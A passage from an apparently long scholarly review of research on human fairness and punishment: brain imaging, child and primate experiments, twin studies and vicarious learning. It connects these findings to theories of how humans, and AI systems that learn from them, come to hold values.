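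The regions don't divide neatly into one for fairness and one for unfairness either. In Güroğlu, Will and Crone's *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions* (2014), participants chose between an even split and an uneven one that favoured either themselves or the other person. The anterior insula was active when they chose the uneven split, whoever gained from it, so it can respond when nobody has mistreated anyone. When they chose a split that favoured the other person, the ventral striatum was active too, so it can respond to generosity that makes the shares less equal.

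Elizabeth Tricomi, a psychologist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues found a brain response that looks like a taste for equality. As Melinda Wenner Moyer describes in *Scientific American*, one man in each pair received a bonus at the start. When he later imagined more money going to the other man, his reward regions became more active, although he would gain nothing. We would expect this response from someone with a high β in Fehr and Schmidt's model, meaning someone who dislikes being ahead.

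### Punishing as a victim and as an onlooker

The men in the 2004 experiment had all lost money to the person they were punishing, so their caudate activity could reflect revenge. Strobel, Zimmermann and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond revenge*, therefore had 24 students in Giessen punish dictators both as victims and as onlookers. In each role, the students saw 60 divisions of 20 euros, all based on real people's decisions. They could spend up to four points punishing each dictator. Each point took 2.50 euros from the dictator in half the rounds and only 50 cents in the other half.

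Whether the students were victims or onlookers, their caudate and nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum) were more active when they punished than when they didn't. The accumbens was more active overall when the students were victims, which suggests that they had something extra at stake. Onlookers who scored higher on an altruism questionnaire also punished more, with a correlation of 0.42.

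These results have a serious weakness. The students nearly always punished unfair divisions and left fair ones alone, so comparing rounds with and without punishment also means comparing unfair divisions with fair ones. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the activity may come from judging the division. The comparison between strong and weak punishment avoids this problem, and the caudate was more active when punishment was strong. But this difference wasn't clearly limited to rounds in which the students punished, so it might partly reflect having more power over the dictator, whether or not they used it.

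The students spent about as many points when each point took 50 cents from the dictator as when it took 2.50 euros. If they had wanted each greedy dictator to lose a particular sum, they would presumably have spent fewer points when each one took more. They seem instead to have spent according to how bad they thought the division was, perhaps to express disapproval.

Onlookers also show striatal activity when they help a victim. Hu, Strang and Weber (2015), in *Helping or punishing strangers*, let people in the scanner choose between taking money from an unfair dictator and giving money to his victim. Each unit they spent took three from the dictator or gave three to the victim. The striatum was more active during both kinds of decision than when a computer decided for them. If this activity reflects reward, onlookers can find it rewarding to put an injustice right without punishing anyone.

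But participants pressed no buttons in the computer's rounds, and the striatum is involved in movement and choice as well as reward, so part of the difference may come from making a decision and acting on it. Hu and colleagues also excluded 11 of their 36 participants, nine of whom had made too few decisions to punish. The remaining 25 were all willing to do both.

### Does the result hold when researchers pool the studies?

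In their review *Neural components of altruistic punishment* (2015), Du and Chang thought the evidence was converging on a role for the striatum in altruistic punishment. *A meta-analysis on shared and distinct neural correlates*, by Boccadoro, Wagels and colleagues (2021), gives that view less support. It combined 24 fMRI studies of the ultimatum game, with 692 participants in total. The method replaces each reported coordinate of brain activity with a cloud of probability, to allow for error in its location, and identifies where clouds from different studies overlap more than they would by chance.

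Boccadoro and colleagues found reliable overlap in the anterior insula on both sides and in several frontal areas that help people handle conflict and control their behaviour. They found none in the striatum. So Sanfey's insula result holds up well across many studies, but the main analysis does not support the idea that punishing is rewarding.

Still, this analysis was a weak test of the idea, because 22 of its 31 comparisons were between unfair and fair offers, and only nine were between refusing and accepting. Its results therefore mostly reflect how the brain responds to receiving an offer. When the researchers analysed the nine comparisons of refusals separately, they found a single cluster that included part of the insula and the putamen (another part of the striatum). They warn that nine comparisons are too few for a reliable result.

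The putamen also appeared when the meta-analysis compared its ultimatum games with 19 studies of retaliation, in which players could, for example, blast an opponent with loud noise without giving anything up themselves. But that cluster, too, lay on the border between the putamen and the insula, so it is weak evidence for reward. The meta-analysis covered only fMRI studies of the ultimatum game, so it left out the 2004 PET experiment and the experiments with onlookers. The claim that the caudate responds to punishing still depends on a few experiments with about 14 to 25 people each.

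In one of the pooled studies, by Cheng and colleagues, 32 people played both the ultimatum game and the impunity game, in which refusing leaves the proposer's money untouched. The study reported ten points in the brain that were more active in both games when people refused unfair offers than when they accepted them. People may be doing partly the same thing when they refuse in either game, and in the impunity game they can't be punishing the proposer.

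### Changing the brain instead of watching it

A scan can show that a brain region is active when people punish, but they might punish just as much without that activity. To test this, researchers have to interfere with the region. In 2006, Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly reduce activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that was more active during unfair offers in Sanfey's experiment. Responders then accepted more unfair offers, even though they still judged them to be very unfair. Pulses on the left side did not increase acceptance.

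Sanfey and colleagues had suggested that this area represented the goal of earning money, which competed with an emotional urge to refuse. If so, disrupting it should have led to more refusals. Knoch and colleagues found fewer, which suggests that the area helps people resist the temptation of the money and act on their sense of fairness. An AI that watched only these responders' choices would conclude that they minded unfairness less than before, while one that collected their judgements would find no change.

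Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found in 2007 that patients with damage to a different area, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the middle of the front of the brain), refused more unfair offers than other people did. This area helps people work out how much they value things, and it was more active in the 2004 experiment when punishment cost money than when it was free. If people refused mainly because this area made them value refusing highly, patients with damage to it should have refused less often. The patients may have been worse at controlling their anger, as Koenigs and Tranel proposed, or the money may have mattered less to them.

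Christian Ruff and colleagues passed weak electric currents through the right lateral prefrontal cortex of people who were deciding how much money to share. When the current made the area more excitable, people shared more if the other player could punish them but less if nobody could. A current that made the area less excitable had the opposite effects. Neither current changed what people thought was fair. Sharing from fear of punishment and sharing voluntarily seem to depend on this area in different ways, although they can look the same to an observer.

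In an experiment published in 2008, Molly Crockett and her colleagues temporarily lowered people's levels of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. They did this by giving them a drink that lacked tryptophan, which the body needs to make serotonin. The participants refused more unfair offers than they did after an ordinary drink, although their mood and their judgements of what was fair had not changed.

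The team added brain scans in a 2013 experiment. The ventral striatum responded to fair treatment and the dorsal striatum to punishing. Lowering serotonin weakened the response to fairness and strengthened the response to punishing, and the people whose dorsal striatum response changed most also changed their punishing most. This is the best evidence that the striatum plays some part in causing punishment, but the drink used to lower serotonin affects the whole brain, so the experiment can't show that the striatum alone was responsible.

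In a further test, people with lowered serotonin punished more when someone had treated them unfairly, but not when the victim was a stranger. The treatment therefore seems to have strengthened retaliation without making people care more about fairness in general. Together with the difference between the two parts of the striatum, this supports treating a liking for fair treatment and a desire to retaliate as separate, and an AI that inferred one from the other could easily misjudge a person.

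### From an active region to a motive

Most of the claims about reward in these studies rest on the same argument, that punishing must be rewarding because a region that is active when people win money is also active when they punish. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack examined this kind of argument, known as reverse inference, in 2006. He pointed out that it supports its conclusion only to the extent that the region is active during reward and inactive otherwise.

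Suppose a region is active in 60 per cent of tasks that involve reward and in 20 per cent of tasks that don't. A researcher who has no idea whether punishing is rewarding puts the probability at one half. She then scans people who are punishing and finds the region active. By Bayes' rule, the probability becomes

P(reward | active) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75.

That leaves one chance in four that punishing is not rewarding. Whatever probability she starts with, the scan multiplies the odds by 3, because the region is three times as likely to be active when there is a reward. If she had started at 20 per cent, she would end at 43. If the region were active in only 5 per cent of tasks without reward, the scan would raise her probability from 50 to 92 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but Poldrack did a similar calculation from a database of real studies. He found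 that activity in Broca's area, which is known for its role in language, raised the probability that a task involved language from 50 per cent to only about 69 per cent.

The striatum is active in many tasks besides those with rewards, including ones that involve movement, surprise or learning. The insula responds to an even wider range of things, so it is risky to call its response to an 8–2 split "disgust". More studies don't help much if they share a flaw. For example, two experiments that compare acting with doing nothing could both find striatal activity for that reason alone.

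The 2004 experiment is stronger evidence than this calculation suggests. It compared punishing with very similar situations, and the researchers predicted that men with more caudate activity would pay more to punish, and those men did. There would be no reason to expect this if the caudate were responding only to an action that had consequences. However, men who cared more about punishing B may also have thought harder about it during the minute in the scanner, which could have raised their caudate activity without their expecting any satisfaction.

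### Wanting and liking

Even a genuine reward signal may not mean that people enjoy punishing. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting something, or being driven to get it, from liking it once one has it. Dopamine is the chemical messenger most closely linked to reward. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum stop seeking food and starve unless someone feeds them. But when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths, they still lick their lips as healthy rats do, so they seem to like sugar without wanting it. The reverse happens in addiction, when people crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

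De Quervain and colleagues scanned men while they decided whether to punish. The caudate activity came before the punished player lost his money, and it correlated with how much the men were willing to pay to punish him. That fits wanting to punish at least as well as liking it. A strong drive to punish that brought little pleasure would also explain why punishers in the free-rider experiment by Carlsmith and colleagues expected to feel better but felt worse.

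There is better evidence that people like fairness than that they like punishing unfairness, since the students in Tabibnia's study said they were happier with fair offers. This matters for an AI that learns from choices, because choices mostly show what people want at the time. Such an AI might learn to help a user take revenge that the user won't enjoy.

### Born with it, taught it, or glad to have it

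The press reported stronger claims than the experiments supported. Matthew Lieberman, one of Tabibnia's co-authors, said that "we may be hard-wired to treat fairness as a reward", according to Medical Xpress' *Brain reacts to fairness as it does to money and chocolate* (2008). He compared fairness with money, but the adult striatum responds to banknotes because people have learned what they can do with them, so the response to even splits could be learned too. Tricomi was more careful when she spoke to Moyer about her own experiment. She said that no one knew whether the taste for fairness was innate, since both genes and experience affect how the brain works.

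Strobel and colleagues explain much the same activity as a result of learning. They suggest that people punish because they have learned to associate enforcing norms with social rewards, and so expect more reward afterwards. Approval seems to act on the same system. In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008), Keise Izuma and colleagues scanned 19 people and found that the striatum responded both when they won money and when they learned that strangers thought well of them. A punisher whose striatum is active may be expecting approval, even if nobody in the laboratory can see what she does.

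Strobel and colleagues also compared people with different versions of a gene that affects how quickly the brain breaks down dopamine, and found differences in the accumbens response to punishing. But only seven to nine people had each version, far too few for a firm conclusion. The gene also affects dopamine in general, so even a solid result would not show that people inherit a taste for punishing unfairness.

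Sotala's test for an intrinsic value is whether it keeps its appeal after the rewards that once came with it have gone, and a single scan can't show that. Researchers could come closer by repeatedly scanning people as they punish in secret, with no prospect of winning approval or changing anyone's behaviour. If the striatal response and the willingness to pay to punish both lasted, that would suggest people value punishment for its own sake, however they came to value it. It would still leave open whether they endorse valuing it. Many smokers wish they didn't want to smoke, yet de Quervain and colleagues support their reading of the caudate by citing studies in which it responded to nicotine and cocaine.

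## Children, twins, other animals and social learning: are these preferences innate or learned?

Scans of adults' brains can't show whether people are born caring about fairness or learn to. Asking whether fairness is "innate" doesn't help much, because people use the word for several different things. They may mean that a preference appears early in life, develops without anyone teaching it, varies between people because their genes vary, or exists in closely related species. Researchers can test for each of these properties, and a preference can have one without the others.

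Babies have had little time to learn, so an early preference is some evidence that learning didn't produce it. But some learning happens before birth, and newborns already prefer their mother's voice because they heard it in the womb. A preference that appears later may still be innate, since puberty also starts late without being taught. Researchers can measure how much teaching changes the preference in people who already have it, but they can't raise children without any experience of sharing to see whether teaching is necessary. Twin studies can show that genetic differences contribute to differences in behaviour, but not how. If chimpanzees also refused unfair offers, they and humans might have inherited the tendency from a common ancestor, though similar behaviour sometimes evolves independently.

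### Infants

The best-known evidence for an early moral sense comes from a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, who showed infants a puppet show in which a wooden shape with eyes kept trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it back down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants had no such preference when the shape had no eyes and didn't move by itself, so they didn't seem to be choosing the helper just because it pushed upwards.

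In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced happily at the top after being helped. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, infants preferred the hinderer. Other laboratories had mixed results with similar puppet shows. In 2018 Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian pooled the experiments and found that about two thirds of infants had chosen the kinder character.

The ManyBabies project, in which laboratories around the world run the same experiment, published a much larger test in 2024, in which Hamlin took part. The 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and 567 of them gave usable data. Only 49 per cent of infants preferred the helper, about what chance would produce. In the version with a lifeless object, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed the object up, which also did not differ reliably from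 chance. These infants watched videos instead of live puppets, and that may have weakened the effect. Even so, a preference that does not appear when infants watch videos is weak evidence that babies are born with moral preferences.

The hill experiment is also about helping, which differs from dividing things equally. To study fairness, researchers measure how long infants look at an event, assuming that they look longer at what they don't expect. This measures what infants expect, which may differ from what they want. Marco Schmidt and Jessica Sommerville reported in 2011 that 15-month-olds looked longer when someone divided food unequally between two people. In a 2017 study of 150 infants, Talee Ziv and Sommerville found this response in twelve-month-olds but not in six-month-olds. Between those ages, infants who had begun to share things at home were more likely to show it, and among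 older infants it was related to having brothers and sisters. These findings suggest that experience matters from the start.

Some infants may also favor punishing bad behavior. In 2011 Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a puppet that behaved well or badly, and then other puppets that were nice or nasty to it. Five-month-olds preferred the nice puppets however the first puppet had behaved. Eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that was nasty to a badly behaved one, as if they thought the bad puppet deserved it.

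In 2022, Yasuhiro Kanakogi and colleagues gave eight-month-olds a way to punish. The infants watched a screen on which a stone fell and crushed whichever character they looked at. After they had seen one character attack another, they looked more at the attacker. Three control experiments were meant to rule out other explanations. If the infants understood that their gaze made the stone fall, they were engaging in third-party punishment before anyone could have explained the idea to them. But they gave up nothing to punish, each of the five experiments had only 24 infants, and babies look at things for many reasons. After what happened to the hill experiment, it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from this one until many laboratories have repeated it.

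### Children who have something to lose

Older children can give up sweets or stickers, so experimenters can run something close to the adult games. Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris found in 2013 that children between three and eight agreed that they should share stickers equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds did so. The younger children correctly predicted that they would keep more for themselves, so they weren't failing to carry out a plan to share equally. An observer who recorded only what the children said they should do would credit a three-year-old with a value that did not yet influence what she did with her stickers.

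Children object to having less (Fehr and Schmidt's α) years before they object to having more (β). In 2011 Blake and Katherine McAuliffe let children accept a division of sweets or reject it, which left both children with nothing. Children between four and seven gave up one sweet to stop another child from getting four. Only eight-year-olds also rejected divisions that gave them four sweets and the other child one. The earlier objection may not be about fairness. In 2014 McAuliffe, Blake and Felix Warneken found that children refused a smaller share more often when refusing also deprived the other child, which suggests that spite was at least part of the reason.

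A year later McAuliffe, Jillian Jordan and Warneken tested costly third-party punishment. Five- and six-year-olds learned how one absent child had divided sweets with another, and could let the division stand or cancel it so that neither child got anything. In some rounds they had to give up sweets of their own to cancel it. The six-year-olds cancelled selfish divisions more than equal ones even in those rounds, though they cancelled less often when they had to give up sweets. The five-year-olds did not clearly distinguish between selfish and equal divisions. In a second experiment, six-year-olds were less bothered by an unequal division when the child who made it had been generous and kept the smaller share.

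By about six, some children will give something up to punish selfishness towards a stranger. Julia Marshall, Daniel Yudkin and Molly Crockett found in 2021 that children of roughly five to seven will make a sacrifice to punish even when the culprit can't learn anything from it, though they punish considerably more when he can. So the retributive motive behind adults' secret punishments is already present in the first years of school.

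By age six, however, most children have heard adults say "that's not fair" many times and have seen other children lose toys for grabbing. They have also learned what looks fair to others. In experiments that Alex Shaw and colleagues published in 2014, most six- to eight-year-olds were fair when the experimenter knew what they had chosen, but fewer were when they could keep the better prize and still appear fair. Older children flipped a coin in private to decide who got the better prize, and then reported winning more often than chance would predict.

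### What a twin study measures

In 2007 Björn Wallace, David Cesarini, Paul Lichtenstein and Magnus Johannesson had several hundred pairs of Swedish twins play the ultimatum game for real money. They estimated that genetic differences explained more than 40 per cent of the variation in which offers responders refused, and that growing up in the same family explained little.

The method compares identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. If h² is the share of variation due to genes and c² the share due to the common home, identical twins should correlate at h² + c² and fraternal twins at ½h² + c², so h² is twice the difference between the two correlations. If identical twins correlated at 0.4 in the offers they refused and fraternal twins at 0.2, heritability would be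 40 per cent and the common home would contribute nothing. These numbers are only illustrative, and Wallace and colleagues fitted a fuller model. The calculation assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in any way that affects how they bargain.

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences, so the result does not mean that refusing unfair offers is "40 per cent innate". Genes build five fingers on each hand, yet the heritability of finger number is close to zero, because nearly everyone who has fewer lost them in an accident. A trait can also be highly heritable without being innate. The philosopher Ned Block gave the example of wearing earrings, which was highly heritable when only women did it, because wearers and non-wearers differed in their chromosomes.

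Heritability also changes when only the environment does. Suppose genes contribute 40 units of variance to refusals and environments 60, so that heritability is 40 per cent. If schools then taught every child the same rule about sharing and the environmental part fell to 20, heritability would rise to 40/60, or 67 per cent. The extra teaching would make the trait look more innate, although no one's genes had changed.

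The heritability estimate also doesn't show what the genes do. Someone who inherits a short temper will refuse more low offers than a calmer person, and someone who inherits a weaker interest in money may do so too. Neither trait requires a gene related to fairness. The twin study is good evidence that upbringing doesn't explain all the differences between responders, but it can't show that people are born disliking an 8–2 split.

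### Monkeys and chimpanzees

Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported in 2003 that capuchin monkeys reject unequal rewards. Five females learned to hand an experimenter a token in return for a slice of cucumber. They nearly always made the trade when the monkey in the next cage got cucumber too. When the neighbour got a grape, which capuchins like much better, they often refused to hand over the token or take the cucumber. They refused even more often when the neighbour got the grape without doing anything.

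But refusing left the neighbour with her grape. The monkeys were in something like an impunity game, so even if they minded the inequality, refusing neither reduced it nor punished anyone. A simpler explanation is that a monkey who can see a grape is disappointed with a cucumber. Two groups tested this in 2006. Peter Roma and colleagues found that capuchins refused cucumber after getting grapes themselves, and that what the neighbour got made no difference. Dominique Dubreuil and colleagues traced the refusals to the sight of better food.

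The most thorough check came in 2024, when Oded Ritov, Christoph Völter, Nichola Raihani and Jan Engelmann reanalysed the raw data from 23 studies of 18 species, with more than 60,000 observations. They found no evidence that animals refuse food because another animal gets more. Engelmann and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that chimpanzees refuse poor food more when a human hands it out than when a machine does, whether or not another chimpanzee is there. The chimpanzees may expect better from a person who could have given them nicer food, which is a social reaction but doesn't involve comparing shares.

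Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2007) also had chimpanzees play the ultimatum game, using the design that Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher had used with people but replacing money with raisins. The proposer chose between two trays, one with 8 raisins for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and pulled the chosen tray halfway. The responder could pull it the rest of the way or leave it, in which case neither got any. Among humans, 44 per cent refused the 8–2 offer when the proposer could have offered an even split. The chimpanzees almost never refused it, whatever the other tray held, and the only offers they often refused were those that gave them nothing.

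Darby Proctor and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in 2013 with six chimpanzees. A proposer chose between a token that divided food equally and one that favoured the proposer, and a partner had to pass the token on before either was fed. Proposers chose the equal token more often in this setup than when the partner had no say. Proctor and colleagues took this for a human-like sense of fairness, but no responder refused an unequal token. Jensen, Call and Tomasello replied that the responders were behaving as if only food mattered. They seem to be right, since no chimpanzee in either experiment gave up food over an unfair share. The proposers' choices are harder to explain, but with only six animals they may be due to chance.

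Chimpanzees do retaliate. In another experiment from 2007, Jensen, Call and Tomasello let chimpanzees collapse a table of food that was out of their reach. They often did so when another chimpanzee had stolen the food from them, but much less often when a human had taken it and given it to the other chimpanzee, even though the resulting inequality was the same. In 2012, Katrin Riedl and colleagues found that chimpanzees didn't punish a thief who had robbed a third chimpanzee, even when given the chance.

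An urge to hit back at whoever takes one's food is probably older than our species. This fits Crockett's finding that lowering people's serotonin increased retaliation but not punishment on a stranger's behalf. There is no good evidence that any other animal dislikes unequal shares as such or accepts a loss to defend a stranger. Those tendencies could still be innate in humans, having evolved in the six million years or so since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, but we can't show that by comparing humans with other animals.

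### Learning to punish from someone else

If people's preferences about unfairness are learned, it should be possible to change them by teaching. Oriel FeldmanHall, Ross Otto and Elizabeth Phelps did this with adults in 2018. At first, as in FeldmanHall's earlier experiments, participants mostly responded to unfair splits by compensating themselves and leaving the other player's money alone. They then made the same decisions on behalf of a single stranger, and after each decision they found out what the stranger would have wanted. For some participants, the stranger wanted heavy punishment. When those participants went back to deciding for themselves, they punished more than they had at the start, even though nobody had asked them to change.

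People readily punish someone who has cheated them, but it is harder to persuade them to turn down an unfair offer that benefits them. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, tried this with 200 Americans recruited online. Each participant first responded to 25 ultimatum offers of 10 to 90 cents out of a dollar. For the next 100 offers, the participant decided on behalf of another responder, the "Teacher", and learned after each one whether the Teacher would have accepted or refused. The participant then responded to 25 more offers on their own behalf. The researchers had made up the proposers, but told the participants that they were real people.

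Half of the participants had a Teacher who usually refused low offers and accepted the rest. The other half had one who also refused offers of 70 and 90 cents, so that neither player got anything. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people afterwards refused offers made to them.

| Proposer's share : responder's share | Teacher refused only low offers | Teacher refused all uneven offers |
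|---|---|---|
| 90 : 10 | +18 | +14 |
| 70 : 30 | +14 | +12 |
| 50 : 50 | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| 30 : 70 | no reliable change | +9 |
| 10 : 90 | no reliable change | +12 |

People who had served the stricter Teacher became more willing to give up 90 cents because the proposer would get only 10. They treated even splits as before, so they hadn't simply got into the habit of refusing. Their fairness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, also fell by about half a point for offers of 70 cents and three quarters of a point for offers of 90. Among people who had served the other Teacher, ratings of these offers rose slightly.

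To find out how participants had worked out what the Teacher wanted, the researchers then compared six models of the choices participants made on the Teacher's behalf. In the simplest learning model, a person keeps a separate score for each response to each kind of offer, and after every decision moves that score a little towards 1 if the Teacher approved and towards 0 if not. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, and it had described the 2018 results reasonably well. In the rival "preference inference" model, a person assumes that the Teacher has an α and a β, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and uses each piece of feedback to estimate their size.

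Suppose the Teacher refuses 70 cents when the proposer would get 30. Accepting is worth 70 − 40β to a person who dislikes being ahead, where β measures how much they dislike each cent of the gap. Refusing is worth 0, so the Teacher's β must be above 1.75. Refusing 90 cents, when the proposer would get 10, only requires 90 − 80β to be below 0, or β above 1.125. A learner that has inferred the Teacher's β from the offers of 70 cents can therefore predict that the Teacher would also refuse 90, without having seen that offer. A learner that keeps a separate score for each offer can't predict this until it gets feedback on 90.

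The preference inference model fitted the data best, even after a penalty for complexity. All three versions of reinforcement learning did worse than a model in which people applied fixed preferences and learned nothing. Zhang and colleagues then tested the prediction about unseen offers on another 200 people, who got no feedback on the most extreme offers. Those with the stricter Teacher still came to refuse offers of 90 cents more often when they decided for themselves, by about 12 percentage points relative to the other group.

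People in this experiment inferred a preference from behaviour, as an inverse reinforcement learner does, and to some extent adopted it themselves. A child who watches her mother turn down an unfairly large share could presumably do the same, without being rewarded for any particular refusal.

This β is remarkable because Fehr and Schmidt assumed that nobody has a β above 1, which would mean destroying a dollar of one's own to reduce one's lead by a dollar. But the new preference was modest. The Teacher refused these offers most of the time, and participants moved only about a tenth of the possible distance. They were also spending only cents, and they made their last decisions directly after the lesson. Some may have concluded that they were expected to refuse uneven offers in this study. Inviting them back a month later, for a game that didn't mention the Teacher, would test whether they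 had acquired a value or had only followed what seemed customary in the experiment.

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, proposes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that humans inherit general-purpose learning of the sort many animals have, and that children build mental machinery specialised for rules by talking and reasoning with the people around them. Evolutionary psychologists usually think the specialised machinery is inherited too. Two findings fit Heyes's view: costly punishment appears late in childhood, and adults easily pick up a stranger's taste. But neither finding rules out an inherited readiness to learn rules about sharing more easily than other rules. The obvious comparison would be to try teaching people to prefer being cheated, which no one did in these experiments.

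### What the genome could contain

Writers on AI alignment have had a version of this dispute, because they hope that understanding how humans come to care about things will show how a machine could. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory. They think that the genome provides a learning brain and some fairly simple rewards, and that nearly everything else we value is learned. They describe a value as a "shard", a learned tendency that becomes active in situations like those where it led to reward before. A child who has enjoyed juice develops a shard that makes them more likely to choose plans that involve juice. If people have smiled at the child for splitting a biscuit, the child also develops a shard that makes even splits more likely, and the two shards may later conflict.

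Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* gives the main argument that these preferences aren't innate. Genes can connect a simple face detector to the cells of the retina, because those cells are in a predictable place, and they can make the sight of a cute face rewarding. But each brain learns the concept of a higher-status person, or of an unfair share, and stores it in different neurons, so genes can't contain instructions to attach a bad feeling to it.

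In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that the theory that genes set up only a few rewards at birth and experience does the rest is close to a blank-slate theory and doesn't fit behaviour genetics. He says that political, religious and moral values are all moderately heritable, as is sensitivity to injustice, and that the home in which people grow up explains little of the variation. If the theory were right, he would expect the influence of genes to fade with age, but the heritability of many traits rises. He also thinks the argument that values are inaccessible to the genome proves too much, because genes don't contain a picture of a finished heart either, yet evolution produced hearts by keeping the variants that worked.

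Shard theory's defenders replied to Miller that they would have guessed a heritability of about 50 per cent for most traits, including values. Their claim is about the mechanism. Mathematical ability is also heritable, but hardly anyone thinks the genome encodes algebra, and genes could influence the ability by changing how quickly some part of the brain learns. In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, answered the point about age. If people differ in what they innately find rewarding, they need time to find the ideas and ways of living that suit them. A child who would like authoritarian ideas, for example, can't adopt them before she has heard of any.

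The reply succeeds on this point. We would expect a heritability of 40 per cent for ultimatum refusals whether Miller or Pope and Turner were right, since inherited differences in temper or in the pleasure of approval would produce it. Miller then raised a better objection. Evolution, he wrote, leaves to the environment whatever the environment reliably supplies, so a preference can depend on experience and still be an adaptation. People who label a preference "learned" tend to stop asking what function it serves. Punishment on a stranger's behalf does seem to have a function, since Jordan and her colleagues found that punishers earn trust by it. But people can also learn from experience that punishing earns trust, so this finding doesn't show whether the preference is innate or learned either.

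The evidence does count against an innate detector for unfairness. The monkeys don't have one, the hill experiment no longer supports anything similar in babies, and children don't object to having more than others until they are about eight. This is roughly what we would expect from Turner's argument. The weakness of shard theory is that it is compatible with almost any finding, because Pope and Turner leave open which simple rewards we are born with. It doesn't explain why children in their first school years already give something up to make a culprit worse off when he will learn nothing from it, or why they don't all learn to keep their sweets instead.

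Byrnes has tried to fill in the list of innate drives. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a part that the genome specifies in detail, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part supplies the innate drives. *Social drives 1* describes these as a reward function with dozens of entries, such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". Byrnes agrees with Turner that genes can't point directly to a learned concept, so he looks for indirect ways they could do so.

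Byrnes uses fear of spiders to illustrate how this could work. A crude detector in the brainstem reacts to something small that skitters. At the same moment, attention jumps to the spider, and a nearby learning circuit records which thoughts were active. From then on, the thought of a spider or the word itself is enough to cause a shiver. Byrnes thinks that other people set off similar detectors through faces, voices and footsteps, and that the brain likewise learns to react to the mere thought of a person. In his account, another circuit then makes it pleasant to think that someone we like feels good or that someone we hate feels bad. The same circuit makes it rewarding when someone we like feels good while thinking about us, which we experience as a wish for approval.

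The 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* treats the sense of justice, like friendship and spite, as a result of innate drives rather than a drive itself. In this scheme, an adult's many likes and dislikes come from a much shorter innate list and a lifetime of experience. Byrnes says that no gene is responsible for his liking a particular river near his home, though genes probably affect what he finds beautiful.

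It is fairly clear how a wish for approval would make people follow norms, but a reader of *Social drives 2* (2025) asked how it could make them punish others. If nobody punished yet, nobody would have learned that punishing wins approval, so punishment would never begin. Byrnes answered in two steps. Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi. Since Beth is making Alice's evening worse, Alice starts to see her a little less as a friend and more as an enemy, and at the extreme she gets angry and enjoys Beth's discomfort. Everyone learns from such scenes that people get angry at those who do what they dislike. Now suppose Carol admires Doris, who cares about honesty. If Carol gets angry with a liar, Doris will conclude that Carol cares about honesty too, and Carol can foresee this and enjoys the prospect.

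This two-step account fits the results from games and animals better than its rivals. The first step needs no norms and no audience. Chimpanzees who collapse a thief's table are at this step, and so may be the ultimatum responders who punished just as much when the experimenter couldn't find out. The second step depends on what others will think, and onlookers in the Pennsylvania experiment punished more when they had an audience. Enjoying an enemy's discomfort would also explain why people punish in secret.

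Byrnes's account fits the Teacher experiments less well. Participants knew nothing about the Teacher, had no reason to admire them and could not win their approval, yet they partly adopted the Teacher's preferences. Perhaps plain imitation matters more than Byrnes allows. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a Teacher they admire and others one they despise. On Byrnes's account, the first group should change much more, and the second might even shift away from the Teacher's preferences.

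Byrnes calls his examples of social drives speculative and oversimplified, and says that nobody has yet found the groups of neurons that would represent friend and enemy. He arrived at the account partly by thinking about everyday life, so it is unsurprising that it fits everyday behaviour, but it does make predictions that could turn out false.

The three positions imply different ways for an AI to learn a person's values. Miller suggests that it could start from her DNA or her relatives' values. This would be a weak start for predicting which offers she refuses in the ultimatum game. If heritability is 40 per cent and the family home has no effect, identical twins' refusals correlate at about 0.4, so one twin's refusals account for 0.4², or 16 per cent, of the variation in the other's. For ordinary siblings the figure is 4 per cent. The AI would probably learn more by watching her turn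 down a few offers.

If Pope and Turner are right, a few offers won't be enough to learn her taste for fairness, because it may consist of several habits from different parts of her life. She might insist on equal shares among friends and bargain ruthlessly over a used car, with no single α that explains both. The system would have to watch her in many settings and be cautious about applying what it learned in one to another. The Teacher experiments suggest that people's tastes are somewhat more unified, since people who learned about offers of 70 cents applied the lesson to offers of 90 cents, but those offers came in the same game within the same hour.

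On Byrnes's account, the system would have to know about her relationships as well as how money was divided. The same 8–2 split could be a joke from her sister and an insult from a rival. How she punishes would depend on who she sees as an enemy and whose good opinion she wants. Records of anonymous games leave all of this out, because experimenters take great care to keep players from knowing who they are playing with.

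## Fairness and punishment across cultures and situations

If people learn much of their sense of fairness from those around them, those who grow up in different places should play the same games differently. For a long time researchers found little sign of this, but nearly all their players were university students. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta made similar offers in the ultimatum game. Then in 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. Their most common offer was 15 per cent of the money. More than three quarters of their offers were below 30 per cent, and responders refused only one.

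### Ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies

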